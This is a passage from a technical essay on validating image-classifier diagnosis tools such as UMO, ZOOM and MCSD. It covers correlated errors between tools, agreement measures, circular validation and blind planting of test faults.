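| Link between words and edits | CLIP | CLIP | CLIP |
| Source of the attributes | Generated list | Generated list | User |

If CLIP tends to associate any brightening of a cat's eyes with the phrase "green eyes", all three runs may report green eyes. The comparison is good evidence that UMO's answer doesn't depend on one generative model, but it doesn't test whether CLIP named the edits correctly.

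### Agreement on something that is not a fault

The three runs may also have correctly identified what the classifier responds to without finding a fault. Vertical pupils and pointed ears are typical of cats, so a good classifier should respond to them. Luo and colleagues also found that a cat/dog classifier was sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, which they call "cat-biased traits" that rarely appear in photographs of dogs.

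CLIP is supposed to prevent edits that change the animal's class, but it may still classify an image as a cat after an edit has removed some of the cat's features. Luo and colleagues asked 34 people whether ZOOM's edited images still showed the same class as the originals. For animals, the agreement rate was about 90% in one group and 88% in the other, so some edits may have changed more than intended.

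Relying on pupils could still cause failures. Cats' pupils are round in dim light, and a classifier that depended heavily on pupil shape might mistake those cats for dogs. A tester could check this by comparing the classifier's accuracy on cats with round pupils to its accuracy on cats with vertical ones. The agreement among the three runs doesn't settle this, because it concerns what the classifier responds to, not how often it is wrong.

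The collar is a better candidate for a fault, since putting a collar on a cat doesn't make it a dog. But ZOOM did not report it. A developer who ranked the attributes by how many runs reported them would put ordinary feline features above the collar, which most needs investigating.

### How much a second report adds

Bayes' rule gives the value of agreement in numbers. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a suspected fault is real before any tool has run. Let $a$ be the probability of the observed reports if the fault is real, and $b$ their probability if it isn't. The probability that the fault is real, given the reports, is

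$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{reports})=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}$$

In this example, 10% of suspected faults are real, and each tool reports 70% of the real ones and 10% of the others.

| Evidence | $a$ | $b$ | Probability that the fault is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool reports it | 0.70 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Two tools with independent errors report it | 0.49 | 0.01 | 84% |
| Two tools with shared errors report it | 0.65 | 0.08 | 47% |

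If the tools' errors are independent, both falsely report the same fault only 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10), so a second report nearly doubles the probability that the fault is real. In the last row, each tool is as accurate as before, but they make the same false report 8% of the time and are correct together 65% of the time, so the second report adds only three percentage points.

A tester can estimate the joint false-report rate with control models that lack the fault. The tester runs both tools on these models and counts how often both report the fault. In 100 trials, the tools in the example would both report it about once if their errors were independent and about eight times if they shared errors. As with other artificial tests, the rate may differ for natural faults.

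### Different tools can make the same mistakes

Replacing a component with another company's product does not guarantee independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two language models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
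|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong answers are more likely than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than if they guessed at random. An error that two tools are both prone to make is still a problem for a tester, though, whatever its cause.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

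Kim and colleagues also had some models judge the answers of others. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A vision-language model that checks the names produced by another might accept wrong names for the same reason. These experiments used text, so they don't show how strongly the errors of image-naming models are correlated. A tester should measure that correlation before treating two such models as independent.

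Tools may agree only because they use similar mathematics. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction. One method measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, and another, SmoothGrad, averages that measurement over noisy copies of the input. On tables of data about people, these two consistently agreed with each other but disagreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the responses along a path from a blank input to the real one.

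The results for images were more extreme. LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score whole regions of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail matters. If so, LIME and KernelSHAP may agree partly because both scored the same predefined regions.

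*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. Agreement produced this way is not, by itself, evidence that the explanations are correct.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a test without a perfect one to compare it with. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard, a reference test assumed to be correct. They warn that treating one imperfect method as error-free biases the estimated error rates of the others. For example, if a tester treats ZOOM's output as the truth, every real fault that only UMO finds will count as a false report.

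Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the tests' errors are independent among patients with the same true condition. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

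Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, called Mantoux and Tine:

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Neither positive | 528 | 367 |

The six unknowns are the share of people with the disease in each population and each test's false-positive and false-negative rates. Each column has four proportions, but the fourth follows from the other three, so the two columns also give six known numbers. The estimated share of people with tuberculosis was 2.7% in the school district and 72% at the sanatorium. The estimated false-negative rates were 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine.

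Hui and Walter compared these rates with results from 362 patients whose tuberculosis a bacterial culture had proven. Mantoux missed 3.0% of them and Tine missed 3.3%, close to the estimated rates. But this check included only people with the disease. If something made both skin tests positive in healthy people, the method would have counted those people as having tuberculosis, and the culture results would not have revealed the mistake.

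A tester could apply the same method to diagnosis tools by treating each suspected fault as a patient, with "real fault" in place of "disease". The two populations might be suspected faults in classifiers trained on carelessly collected data and those in classifiers trained on balanced data. But the method's assumptions are hard to meet. Faults in the classifiers trained on balanced data would probably be weaker, so the tools would miss more of them, and tools that both rely on CLIP may not make independent errors.

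The two tools with shared errors from the earlier example show how badly this can go wrong. Let 10% of the suspected faults be real in one group and 50% in the other. Applying Hui and Walter's method to the frequencies that these tools would produce gives:

| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real faults that each tool reports | 70% | 93% |
| Share of other suspected faults that each tool reports | 10% | 1.6% |
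| Probability that a fault reported by both is real (first group) | 47% | 99.8% |

The method treats the tools' shared mistakes as real faults, so both tools look far more accurate than they are. The tester can't detect this from the fit, because the model uses all six known numbers to match the frequencies exactly. The problem is well known in medical statistics, and *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) examines how such dependence affects the estimates. A third tool with independent errors may even look less accurate than it is, because it disagrees with the other two.

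Hui and Walter's equations have a second solution in which every positive result means "healthy" and every negative one means "ill". Both solutions give the same frequencies of test results, so researchers have to assume the tests are better than chance. They can't tell from agreement alone whether two tools are usually right or usually wrong in the same way.

Another approach, used by Idan (2024) in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, treats the majority answer as correct when evaluating models that detect unusual items in unlabelled data. Idan acknowledges that nobody can check whether errors are independent without knowing which answers are errors, and instead chooses models that agree on the most unusual items but rank the ordinary ones differently. On ten public datasets, this worked about as well as evaluation with labels. It may be less reliable for diagnosis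 tools, since a shared naming model could make several tools agree on their top attributes while they differ further down.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure for ranked attributes is what Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ attributes that two lists have in common:

$$\text{agreement}(A,B,k)=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

A tester should always compare the fraction of items that two top-$k$ lists share with the fraction expected by chance, which is $k/N$ when there are $N$ candidates. In one of their tests, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. For UMO's top six out of 88, random lists would average 0.07.

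Krishna and colleagues also define stricter measures that require features to have the same rank or the same direction of effect. Direction matters for counterfactual edits. If one tool finds that darker fur makes the classifier predict "dog" and another finds that it makes it predict "cat", the tools disagree even though both report dark fur. ZOOM's sensitivity score averages the absolute change in the classifier's output, which discards direction, so a tester would have to record the signed changes separately.

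Rank correlations over the whole list are less useful. Kendall's tau, a common one, measures how often two lists put the same pair of items in the same order. Idan objects that it gives every pair equal weight, so swapping two neighbours in the middle of the list counts as much as swapping items from opposite ends. A user of a diagnosis tool will probably read only the top few attributes, so agreement there should count most.

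Methods that agree can also appear to disagree because they list different words with similar meanings. In Wang and colleagues' lipstick test, the top-five lists with and without the uniqueness factor describe the same edit and use the same similarity scores, but they share only "lipstick". Testers should compare the scores before applying the uniqueness factor, or group similar attributes before they see any results.

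A tester can measure the agreement between two slices by dividing the number of images in both by the number in either. Interpreting this overlap also requires the right baseline. Suppose a classifier makes 150 mistakes on 1,000 images, and each of two tools reports a slice of 50 mistakes. Two random sets of 50 images would share 2.5 images on average, but two random sets of 50 mistakes would share about 17. A tester who used the first baseline would treat overlap that arises because both tools select mistakes as evidence that they found the same particular failure.

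This measure can also be low when one slice lies inside another. If one tool reports 100 images of blond men and another reports 30 of those images, all of young men, the score is only 0.3, although the larger slice contains all of the smaller one. A tester comparing two tools should therefore also report what share of each slice lies inside the other.

Written descriptions are the hardest to compare, because "grass" and "outdoors" may refer to the same photographs. Using CLIP to judge whether two phrases match would add another shared component. It is safer to have people mark which images fit each description and then compare the two sets, although people may also disagree about which images fit.

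### Stability and truth

A tester can find out what a report depends on by changing one part of the process at a time and keeping the rest the same.

| What changes | What agreement makes less likely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | An accident of the starting point | Everything the runs share, including the data and all the models |
| Images searched | A quirk of one sample | A bias in how someone collected all the images |
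| Embedding | Groups that exist in only one embedding | The labels, or failures missing from the images |
| Generative model | An artefact of one model's edits | The name given to the edit |
| Naming model | One model's misuse of a word | The edit itself, or a mistake that both naming models make |

Changing the random seed is the easiest test but also the weakest. If a tool always mislabels a change in lighting as a change in hair colour, a thousand seeds may give the same wrong answer. Changing the wording of the prompts is a similar test. Luo and colleagues tried several phrases, such as "a picture of a person with" an attribute, and got similar sensitivity scores each time. This shows that their tool, ZOOM, is stable, but it used CLIP to interpret every phrase, so an error in CLIP could affect all the scores in the same way.

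Using a different embedding can be a much bigger change. The tool in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups mistakes by which training examples influenced them, whereas Domino uses CLIP's embeddings. If both found the same slice, a quirk of CLIP would be unlikely to explain it. But neither tool can find a kind of error that is absent from the images it examines, so running both on the same images would not reveal it.

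In another comparison, Luo and colleagues replaced more of ZOOM's components. They diagnosed an age classifier with a planted bias on bangs using both ZOOM and AttGAN, a generative model that learned to edit 15 attributes from CelebA's labels. Both methods found the classifier sensitive to bangs. It seemed less sensitive to the other attributes with AttGAN, and they suggest this is probably because AttGAN separates attributes more cleanly than StyleGAN does. The agreement supports the finding about bangs, while the difference suggests that some of ZOOM's other scores reflect side effects of its edits.

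Psychologists had the same problem measuring traits that nobody can observe directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish reliability (agreement between very similar methods) from validity (agreement between very different ones). They regard the two as ends of a continuum because independence is a matter of degree. Two runs of the same tool with different seeds are close to the reliability end, while a slice discovery tool and a counterfactual tool that share no models would be much closer to the validity end.

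Campbell and Fiske also require a method to give different results for different traits. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 with one another. But the ratings of a trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The ratings probably reflected the separate traits less than they reflected whether classmates liked the child.

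A tester can apply this requirement by running each tool on several classifiers with different tasks. Suppose UMO and ZOOM share four of their top six attributes when both diagnose a cat/dog classifier. The tester should also compare UMO's list for that classifier with ZOOM's list for one that separates young cats from old ones. If those lists share four attributes too, the tools may just favour features that are easy to edit or name in pictures of cats. Only agreement above this baseline is evidence about the cat/dog classifier.

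### Reading disagreement

Practitioners have no established way to resolve disagreement between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Two diagnosis tools can disagree without either being wrong, because each may have found a different real fault. If a classifier has ten faults and each tool finds four of them at random, the tools will have only 1.6 faults in common on average, even though every report is correct. Low overlap is therefore normal for tools that miss many faults, as PlaneSpot and Domino did on COCO.

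A report from only one tool can still be worth following up. In the earlier example, one report raised the probability of a real fault from 10% to 44%. If the second tool looks for the same fault and doesn't report it, the probability falls to about 21%, which is still about twice the starting value. But if the second tool could not have reported the fault, perhaps because its candidate list had no word for it, the missing report isn't evidence against the fault and the probability stays at 44%.

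The collar in the cat/dog test shows how to distinguish these cases. ZOOM may have omitted it because the user never entered it or because the classifier barely responded to it. The user can add the word "collar" and rerun ZOOM without retraining anything. If the classifier's output changes substantially, the result supports UMO's report. If it hardly changes, the collar may have been a conspicuous part of UMO's edits that did little to flip the prediction.

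Two tools may also describe the same weakness differently. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that repairing one error slice with 20 matching images also improved the classifier on other error slices that shared an attribute with the first, so the slices were not separate bugs. A tester could repair one tool's slice and check whether the classifier also improves on the other tool's slice. The comparison should include unrelated slices, because extra training may improve the classifier everywhere.

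Once a tester has confirmed which reports are real, the overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many faults exist. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one tool found eight real faults, another found six, and three were the same, the estimate is 8 × 6 / 3 = 16. Together the tools found 11 different faults, so about five would remain. The calculation assumes that a fault found by one tool is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. If both tools tend to find the same easy faults, the overlap will be too large and the true number is probably higher than 16.

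## How a validation becomes circular

A validation is circular if its result depends on the same data, component or assumption as the claim it is meant to test. Two tools that share a component can make the same mistakes, and so can a tool and a validation that share one. Sharing does not spoil a check if the check could still have failed had the tool been wrong.

Suppose a tester thinks a report is as likely to be right as wrong. If right reports pass a check 95% of the time and wrong ones pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the report is right from 50% to 95%. If wrong reports pass 60% of the time, a pass raises it only to 61%. If wrong reports also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves it at 50%.

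Much reuse is therefore harmless. A tester can run Domino and Spotlight on the same photographs and score both against CelebA's labels. Domino uses CLIP to group the images, but the labels did not come from CLIP, so a badly grouped slice would get a low score.

### A check that passes either way

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, show how a convincing result can turn out to be almost empty. They trained some classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag pasted onto every image of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the tag, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes and measured how often the answer changed to the tagged class $j$:

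$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x+\text{tag})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big]$$

They called a classifier "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. They then made heatmaps of the pixels that seemed to matter to each classifier, and measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means that two images are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. These are the results for classifiers of dog breeds, all on images with the tag:

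| Heatmap method | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier used it, and the gradient method highlighted it slightly more strongly when it was ignored. The check would therefore have passed with or without the planted fault. A tester who looked only at the first column would conclude that the heatmaps had found the fault, because only the control models' results show otherwise.

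### One model as finder and judge

UMO uses CLIP both to keep the class fixed during the search and to name the edit afterwards. Because the search looks for edits that flip the classifier's answer but not CLIP's, it can favour edits that really change the class but that CLIP misses. Suppose an edit makes a face look younger and CLIP's answer stays the same. UMO will treat the classifier's new, correct answer as a mistake, and CLIP may then name the edit after a side effect. A tester can't detect this problem by counting how often CLIP gives an edited image its original class, because UMO has already optimised that number. People have to classify the edited images, as Luo and colleagues had them do for ZOOM.

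Wang and colleagues tested CLIP's naming separately. They took two pairs of images from their eyeglasses experiment in which the most obvious difference was lipstick, and added 15 distractors to the candidate list, including "lip gloss", "lip piercing" and "red face". Lipstick still had the highest similarity score, at 0.127, followed by "full lips" at 0.111 and "lip gloss" at 0.102.

This check could have failed, because CLIP might have scored "lip gloss" higher. But the test was easy, because both pairs came from a classifier for which UMO had already ranked lipstick first. Seven of the 15 distractors, including "lip fillers" and "blush", also correspond to entries in the full candidate list in the paper's appendix, so UMO had probably already ranked lipstick above them.

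Wang and colleagues also say that lipstick ranked first by a significant margin when they applied the uniqueness factor, which favours attributes unlike those already chosen. The factor always equals 1 for the first attribute chosen, so it could not have changed which attribute ranked first. But it lowered the scores of the attributes closest behind lipstick, which left "lip fillers" second at 0.081 and made lipstick's lead look almost three times as large.

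The distractor test checks only whether CLIP can pick the right word from similar ones for one conspicuous edit. It doesn't test whether CLIP kept the class fixed or whether the lipstick flipped the prediction. Wang and colleagues also didn't try removing the right answer from the list. Without "lipstick", "full lips" would have come first with a score only 13% lower, and a user would have had little reason to doubt it.

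A stronger test would use many pairs with different kinds of edits, including changes to hair and lighting. People who had not seen the candidate list would write down what differed in each pair, and the tester would compare their answers with CLIP's. For half the pairs, the tester would also delete the correct word from the list and check whether the top score fell enough to warn a user.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained two classifiers, one for age and one for big lips, on images that UMO had edited. They then used UMO's own search to evaluate the classifiers, measuring flip resistance, the share of images for which the search failed to flip the classifier's answer.

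| Classifier | Measure | Original | Retrained with ZOOM | Retrained with UMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Flip resistance after 100 search steps | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Age | Accuracy on CelebA | 86.7% | 87.3% | 86.2% |
| Big lips | Flip resistance after 100 search steps | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Big lips | Accuracy on CelebA | 70.0% | 69.7% | 70.0% |

These results show that retraining on UMO's edits protects a classifier against those edits, but not that the edits exposed real faults. If some edits changed a person's apparent age without CLIP detecting it, retraining would have taught the classifier to ignore real signs of age, and its flip resistance would still have risen. The comparison with ZOOM is also unfair, because only one of the retrained classifiers had been trained on the kind of edits used in the test. A tester could attack both classifiers with a third search whose edits neither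 was trained on, and measure their accuracy on labelled photographs of the groups that UMO identified.

### Scoring a tool on what it maximises

Yu and colleagues wanted to judge slices without labels for the true ones, so they proposed a measure called manifold compactness. It starts with a graph in which each image points to its $k$ nearest neighbours in an embedding (they used $k=10$). Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if image $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice $S$ is

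$$\text{MC}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} q_{ij}$$

With $k=10$, this is how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice, on average. It ranges from 0 to 10, and a high value suggests that the slice's images have something in common.

Their tool, MCSD, gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,l_i+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j q_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i\le \alpha n$$

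Here $l_i$ is the classifier's loss on image $i$ (high when the classifier is badly wrong), $n$ is the number of images, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of them that the slice may contain. If every weight is 0 or 1, the double sum equals $|S|\times\text{MC}(S)$. Yu and colleagues prove that the best solution always uses the full size allowed, so for a given size, the second term rewards compactness.

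They then compared MCSD with other tools on compactness. For blond people in CelebA, MCSD scored 8.09, Domino 6.07, Spotlight 5.71 and PlaneSpot 2.92. They also chose $\lambda$, the weight on compactness, by trying seven values and keeping the one that gave the most compact slice, as long as the classifier's accuracy on it was low enough. Their own table of settings shows how much this mattered:

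| $\lambda$ | Classifier's accuracy on the slice | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 2.94 |
| 1 | 19.6% | 4.85 |
| 1.5 | 30.1% | 7.14 |
| 2 (the reported result) | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 3 | 45.1% | 7.99 |

With $\lambda=1$, MCSD would have found a slice on which the classifier did much worse, but come third on compactness, behind Domino and Spotlight. Yu and colleagues measured compactness on separate test images, so MCSD's lead is not specific to the images it searched. But the other tools were not designed to maximise compactness, so the lead is weak evidence that MCSD's slices are more useful.

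Yu and colleagues also scored all four tools against labelled slices in Domino's benchmark, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. This check does not depend on compactness, and MCSD came first for every kind of fault. They argue that compactness is a valid measure because it ranks the tools in nearly the same order as precision does. These are the compactness scores:

| Tool | Correlation | Rare subclass | Noisy labels |
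|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 6.22 | 7.81 | 8.71 |
| Domino | 4.14 | 4.06 | 5.53 |
| Spotlight | 4.78 | 2.67 | 4.20 |
| PlaneSpot | 2.93 | 1.59 | 3.30 |

For rare subclasses and noisy labels, ranking the tools by compactness gives the same order as ranking them by precision. For correlations, Spotlight beats Domino on compactness but loses to it on precision. MCSD's rank adds little evidence, because MCSD maximises compactness directly. The order of the other three tools matches in two of the three columns. If the orders were random and independent, at least two columns would match about 7% of the time. The agreement is also between averages over many classifiers, so it does not show that the more compact of two slices from the same classifier is more likely to be a true failure. For example, a set of near-identical photographs of one person would be very compact, whether or not it was a true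 failure.

Another of their experiments gives better support for MCSD. They retrained classifiers with either extra images of the kinds MCSD had identified, such as blond men, or the same number of random images. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 37.8% to 59.8% with the chosen images and to 42.4% with the random ones. On a collection of chest X-rays, it rose from 40.3% to 70.1% with the chosen images and to 50.0% with the random ones. If MCSD had identified the wrong kinds of images, adding them would probably have helped no more than adding random ones.

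### Planting only what the list can name

A test of whether a tool can name faults is too easy if the tester plants only faults that are already in the tool's vocabulary. Wang and colleagues chose the attributes to plant, smiling, lipstick and bangs, from CelebA's 40 labelled attributes. To get the candidate list, they mentioned CelebA in their prompt to GPT-4 and asked which attributes a classifier might be sensitive to. GPT-4's training data may well have included descriptions of such a widely used dataset, so the list and the planted faults could have come from the same source. UMO could still have failed the test, since it had to choose from a long list, but the test could not show how UMO behaves when the planted fault is missing from the list.

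Konforti and colleagues gave the answer more directly to CB-SLICE, their concept-based tool, when they tested it. After colouring most pairs of ones red in MNIST-Sum, they added "red" to the concepts. They also added the backgrounds to the bird-part concepts for Waterbirds, and the indoor and outdoor attributes to the list for MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs. CelebA's attributes already included blond hair and heavy makeup, so the list contained the relevant attributes in all four datasets. They acknowledge that the tool needs concept labels complete enough to describe the failures. A developer who doesn't know what the fault is can't know whether the labels are complete enough to describe it.

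The remedy is to finalize the candidate list before anyone chooses the faults, and to plant some faults that are not on it. The tester should report results separately for faults the list names exactly, faults for which it has only a related word, and faults it doesn't cover at all. In the last case, the best possible result is a clear sign that no candidate fits.

A published, dated list would also have settled exactly which candidates UMO chose from when it ranked bangs second.

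### Scoring on faults used for tuning

A tester who tries several settings and reports the best score will overestimate the tool even if the settings are equally good. Suppose a tool finds half of all planted faults under any of ten settings, and the tester tries each setting on 20 faults. The number found will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20\times0.5\times0.5}\approx2.2$. If the ten results are independent, the best will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average:

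$$\frac{10+1.54\times2.2}{20}\approx 0.67$$

The tester would report a discovery rate of 67%, but the same setting would find only about 50% of new faults. In practice, the exaggeration is usually smaller because different settings tend to find the same faults. The problem shows up as a score that drops on new faults, as it did when Plumb and colleagues moved from the classifiers they used for tuning to new ones.

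Information about known faults can also leak into a validation through the data. Konforti and colleagues noticed that the official Waterbirds validation images, which researchers use to choose between models, lack the training set's link between birds and backgrounds. Using these images would have brought in information about the known failures, so the team drew new validation images from the training set. They also suggest choosing the number of slices without using known faults, by increasing it until the tool's loss stops improving. On MNIST-Sum, the loss stopped improving between five and ten slices, which is about where the precision scores also levelled off.

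Design decisions need the same care as settings. Wang and colleagues tuned UMO's loss weights by trial and error, and they used the smiling-biased classifier to show the effect of each loss term. That classifier was also one of their three validation cases. If they also used it to choose the weights, UMO's success on it is weaker evidence that the tool works. A developer can avoid this doubt by setting aside some faults until the design is final.

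### Finding and measuring a pattern on the same data

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, or double dipping, as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on how often neurons fire. They then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and the initially quiet ones seem to become more active. But some of those neurons were quiet only by chance, so their activity would probably have risen without any treatment.

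Slice discovery can produce the same illusion. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on every kind of image, so it has no error slices. A tool examines 500 descriptions, each matching 40 images, and reports the one with the most errors. On average, a group will contain four errors. The chance that a particular group contains ten or more is

$$\sum_{m=10}^{40}\binom{40}{m}\,0.1^{m}\,0.9^{40-m}\approx 0.005$$

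If the groups are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 500 will have ten or more errors. The tool would then report a slice with an accuracy of 75% or less, although the classifier is right on 90% of such images. Measuring the slice again on the same 40 images would give the same wrong accuracy, whereas new images would probably give one closer to 90%.

Researchers do not always realise that they are testing a pattern on the same data that suggested it. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* praises one early study for disclosing that its researchers chose which time windows to analyse after inspecting the data. More often, researchers alternate for months between looking at data and testing it, and lose track of which came first. A tester can guard against this by setting aside some images for searching and others for measurement before looking at any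 of them.

### Turning a miss into a discovery

When a tool reports something other than the planted fault, the tester can call it a miss or claim that the tool has found a second, real fault. Wang and colleagues claimed a second fault when UMO ranked brown hair above bangs. They did something similar in the distractor test, where they had described the added words as "contextually incorrect" for the images. Two of those words, "lip fillers" and "red hair", appeared in the final top five, and Wang and colleagues then called all five attributes valid matches.

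Konforti and colleagues do this more systematically. They count a slice as a success if it matches a known fault. They describe unmatched slices as "previously unknown failure modes" and judge them only by looking at examples, so no slice can count against the tool.

Some of their explanations are plausible. In one unmatched slice, the classifier mistook land birds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. In another, it misread a three on the right as a two. But CB-SLICE groups only misclassified images, and a digit classifier will probably misread some threes. To check whether it misreads them unusually often, a tester could compare the error rate for threes with the rates for other digits on new images.

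A report that doesn't match the planted fault may still be correct, so the tester should record the planted fault as missed and list the report separately as unresolved. The report can move to a list of confirmed faults if it passes a test that the tester specified before looking for an explanation.

Testers can measure how easily people find explanations by mixing the tool's slices with decoys, which are random groups of misclassified images, and asking people to explain each group. If people find a convincing pattern in half of the decoys, then a convincing pattern in one of the tool's slices is only weak evidence that the tool found a true failure.

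Known facts about the dataset can also be mistaken for discoveries. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that this kind of circular reasoning has affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade. He recommends building existing knowledge into a benchmark model and testing each proposed discovery against it. For a diagnosis tool, the benchmark could be a list of attributes ranked by how strongly they correlate with the class in the training labels. A tool that only reproduces this list reveals nothing about the classifier beyond what simple counts from the training labels would show.

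### An evaluator who knows the answer

A person who knows the planted fault may recognise it in output that would mean nothing to anyone else. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals.

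Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
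|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and only when its members had been warned what to look for. If Adebayo and colleagues had tested only people who had been warned, TCAV would have seemed able to reveal unknown faults. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, compares explanation methods differently and argues that some may be effective for unknown spurious correlations. In either case, a tester has to measure separately how well people perform without a warning.

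UMO ranks the attributes itself, so it leaves less to the user than these methods do, but people still interpret the output of many diagnosis tools. Yu and colleagues saw that the faces in MCSD's slice of blond people were all male, which they already expected because so few of CelebA's blond people are men. An evaluator's knowledge can also influence which images they inspect, which phrases they count as synonyms and when they stop adjusting the tool, so hiding the answer only at the final scoring stage is too late.

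### Blind planting

One solution is for a separate team to plant the faults and keep them secret until the tool's reports are final. The procedure could work like this:

1. The planting team draws faults at random from a broad list, including some that the tool's candidate list does not name. It trains the classifiers, adds control models without planted faults, and checks that each classifier learned what it was supposed to. The thresholds of 0.85 and 0.1 that Adebayo and colleagues used are one way to do this.
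2. Both teams agree on the scoring rules. These set how many reports the tool may make, how close a match must be, which phrases count as synonyms, and what happens to unexpected findings. They also name the main score, so that nobody can choose the most flattering one afterwards.
3. The planting team seals the answers, for instance by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.
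4. The tool's developers receive the classifiers under neutral names, with the images that the tool needs to search. They do not receive the training sets, where they could find a planted correlation by counting labels. They freeze the settings, run the tool and submit every report.
5. A scorer who doesn't know which classifier produced which report compares the reports with the planted faults. Only then does the planting team reveal the answers.

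The scorer should also compare each report with the faults planted in the other classifiers. Suppose a tool names the right fault for eight of ten classifiers, but its reports also match the other classifiers' faults 30% of the time. A tool would then get about three of those eight successes by repeating popular answers such as "smiling". The control models provide a similar check.

Blind planting keeps the evaluator from knowing which faults were planted, but the two teams may still share assumptions. If both teams think only of visible facial attributes, the test will not include a faint difference between cameras. The planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, whoever plants them.

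### A table of dependencies

A tester can look for circularity by writing down what the tool and the check each use. This example is for UMO's test with planted biases:

| Component | Tool | Check | Mistake that could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Generated faces | Classifiers trained on CelebA photographs | A quirk of CelebA, if the generative models learned from it too |
| Embedding | CLIP | None | None, because a misleading embedding would lower the score |
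| Generator | StyleGAN and a diffusion model | None | An inability to depict some faults, if the tester plants only easy ones |
| Attribute source | GPT-4, prompted with the dataset's name | CelebA's labels | A list with no words for faults outside those labels |
| Namer | CLIP | None, because the planted attribute has a name | None, because a wrong name would count as a miss |
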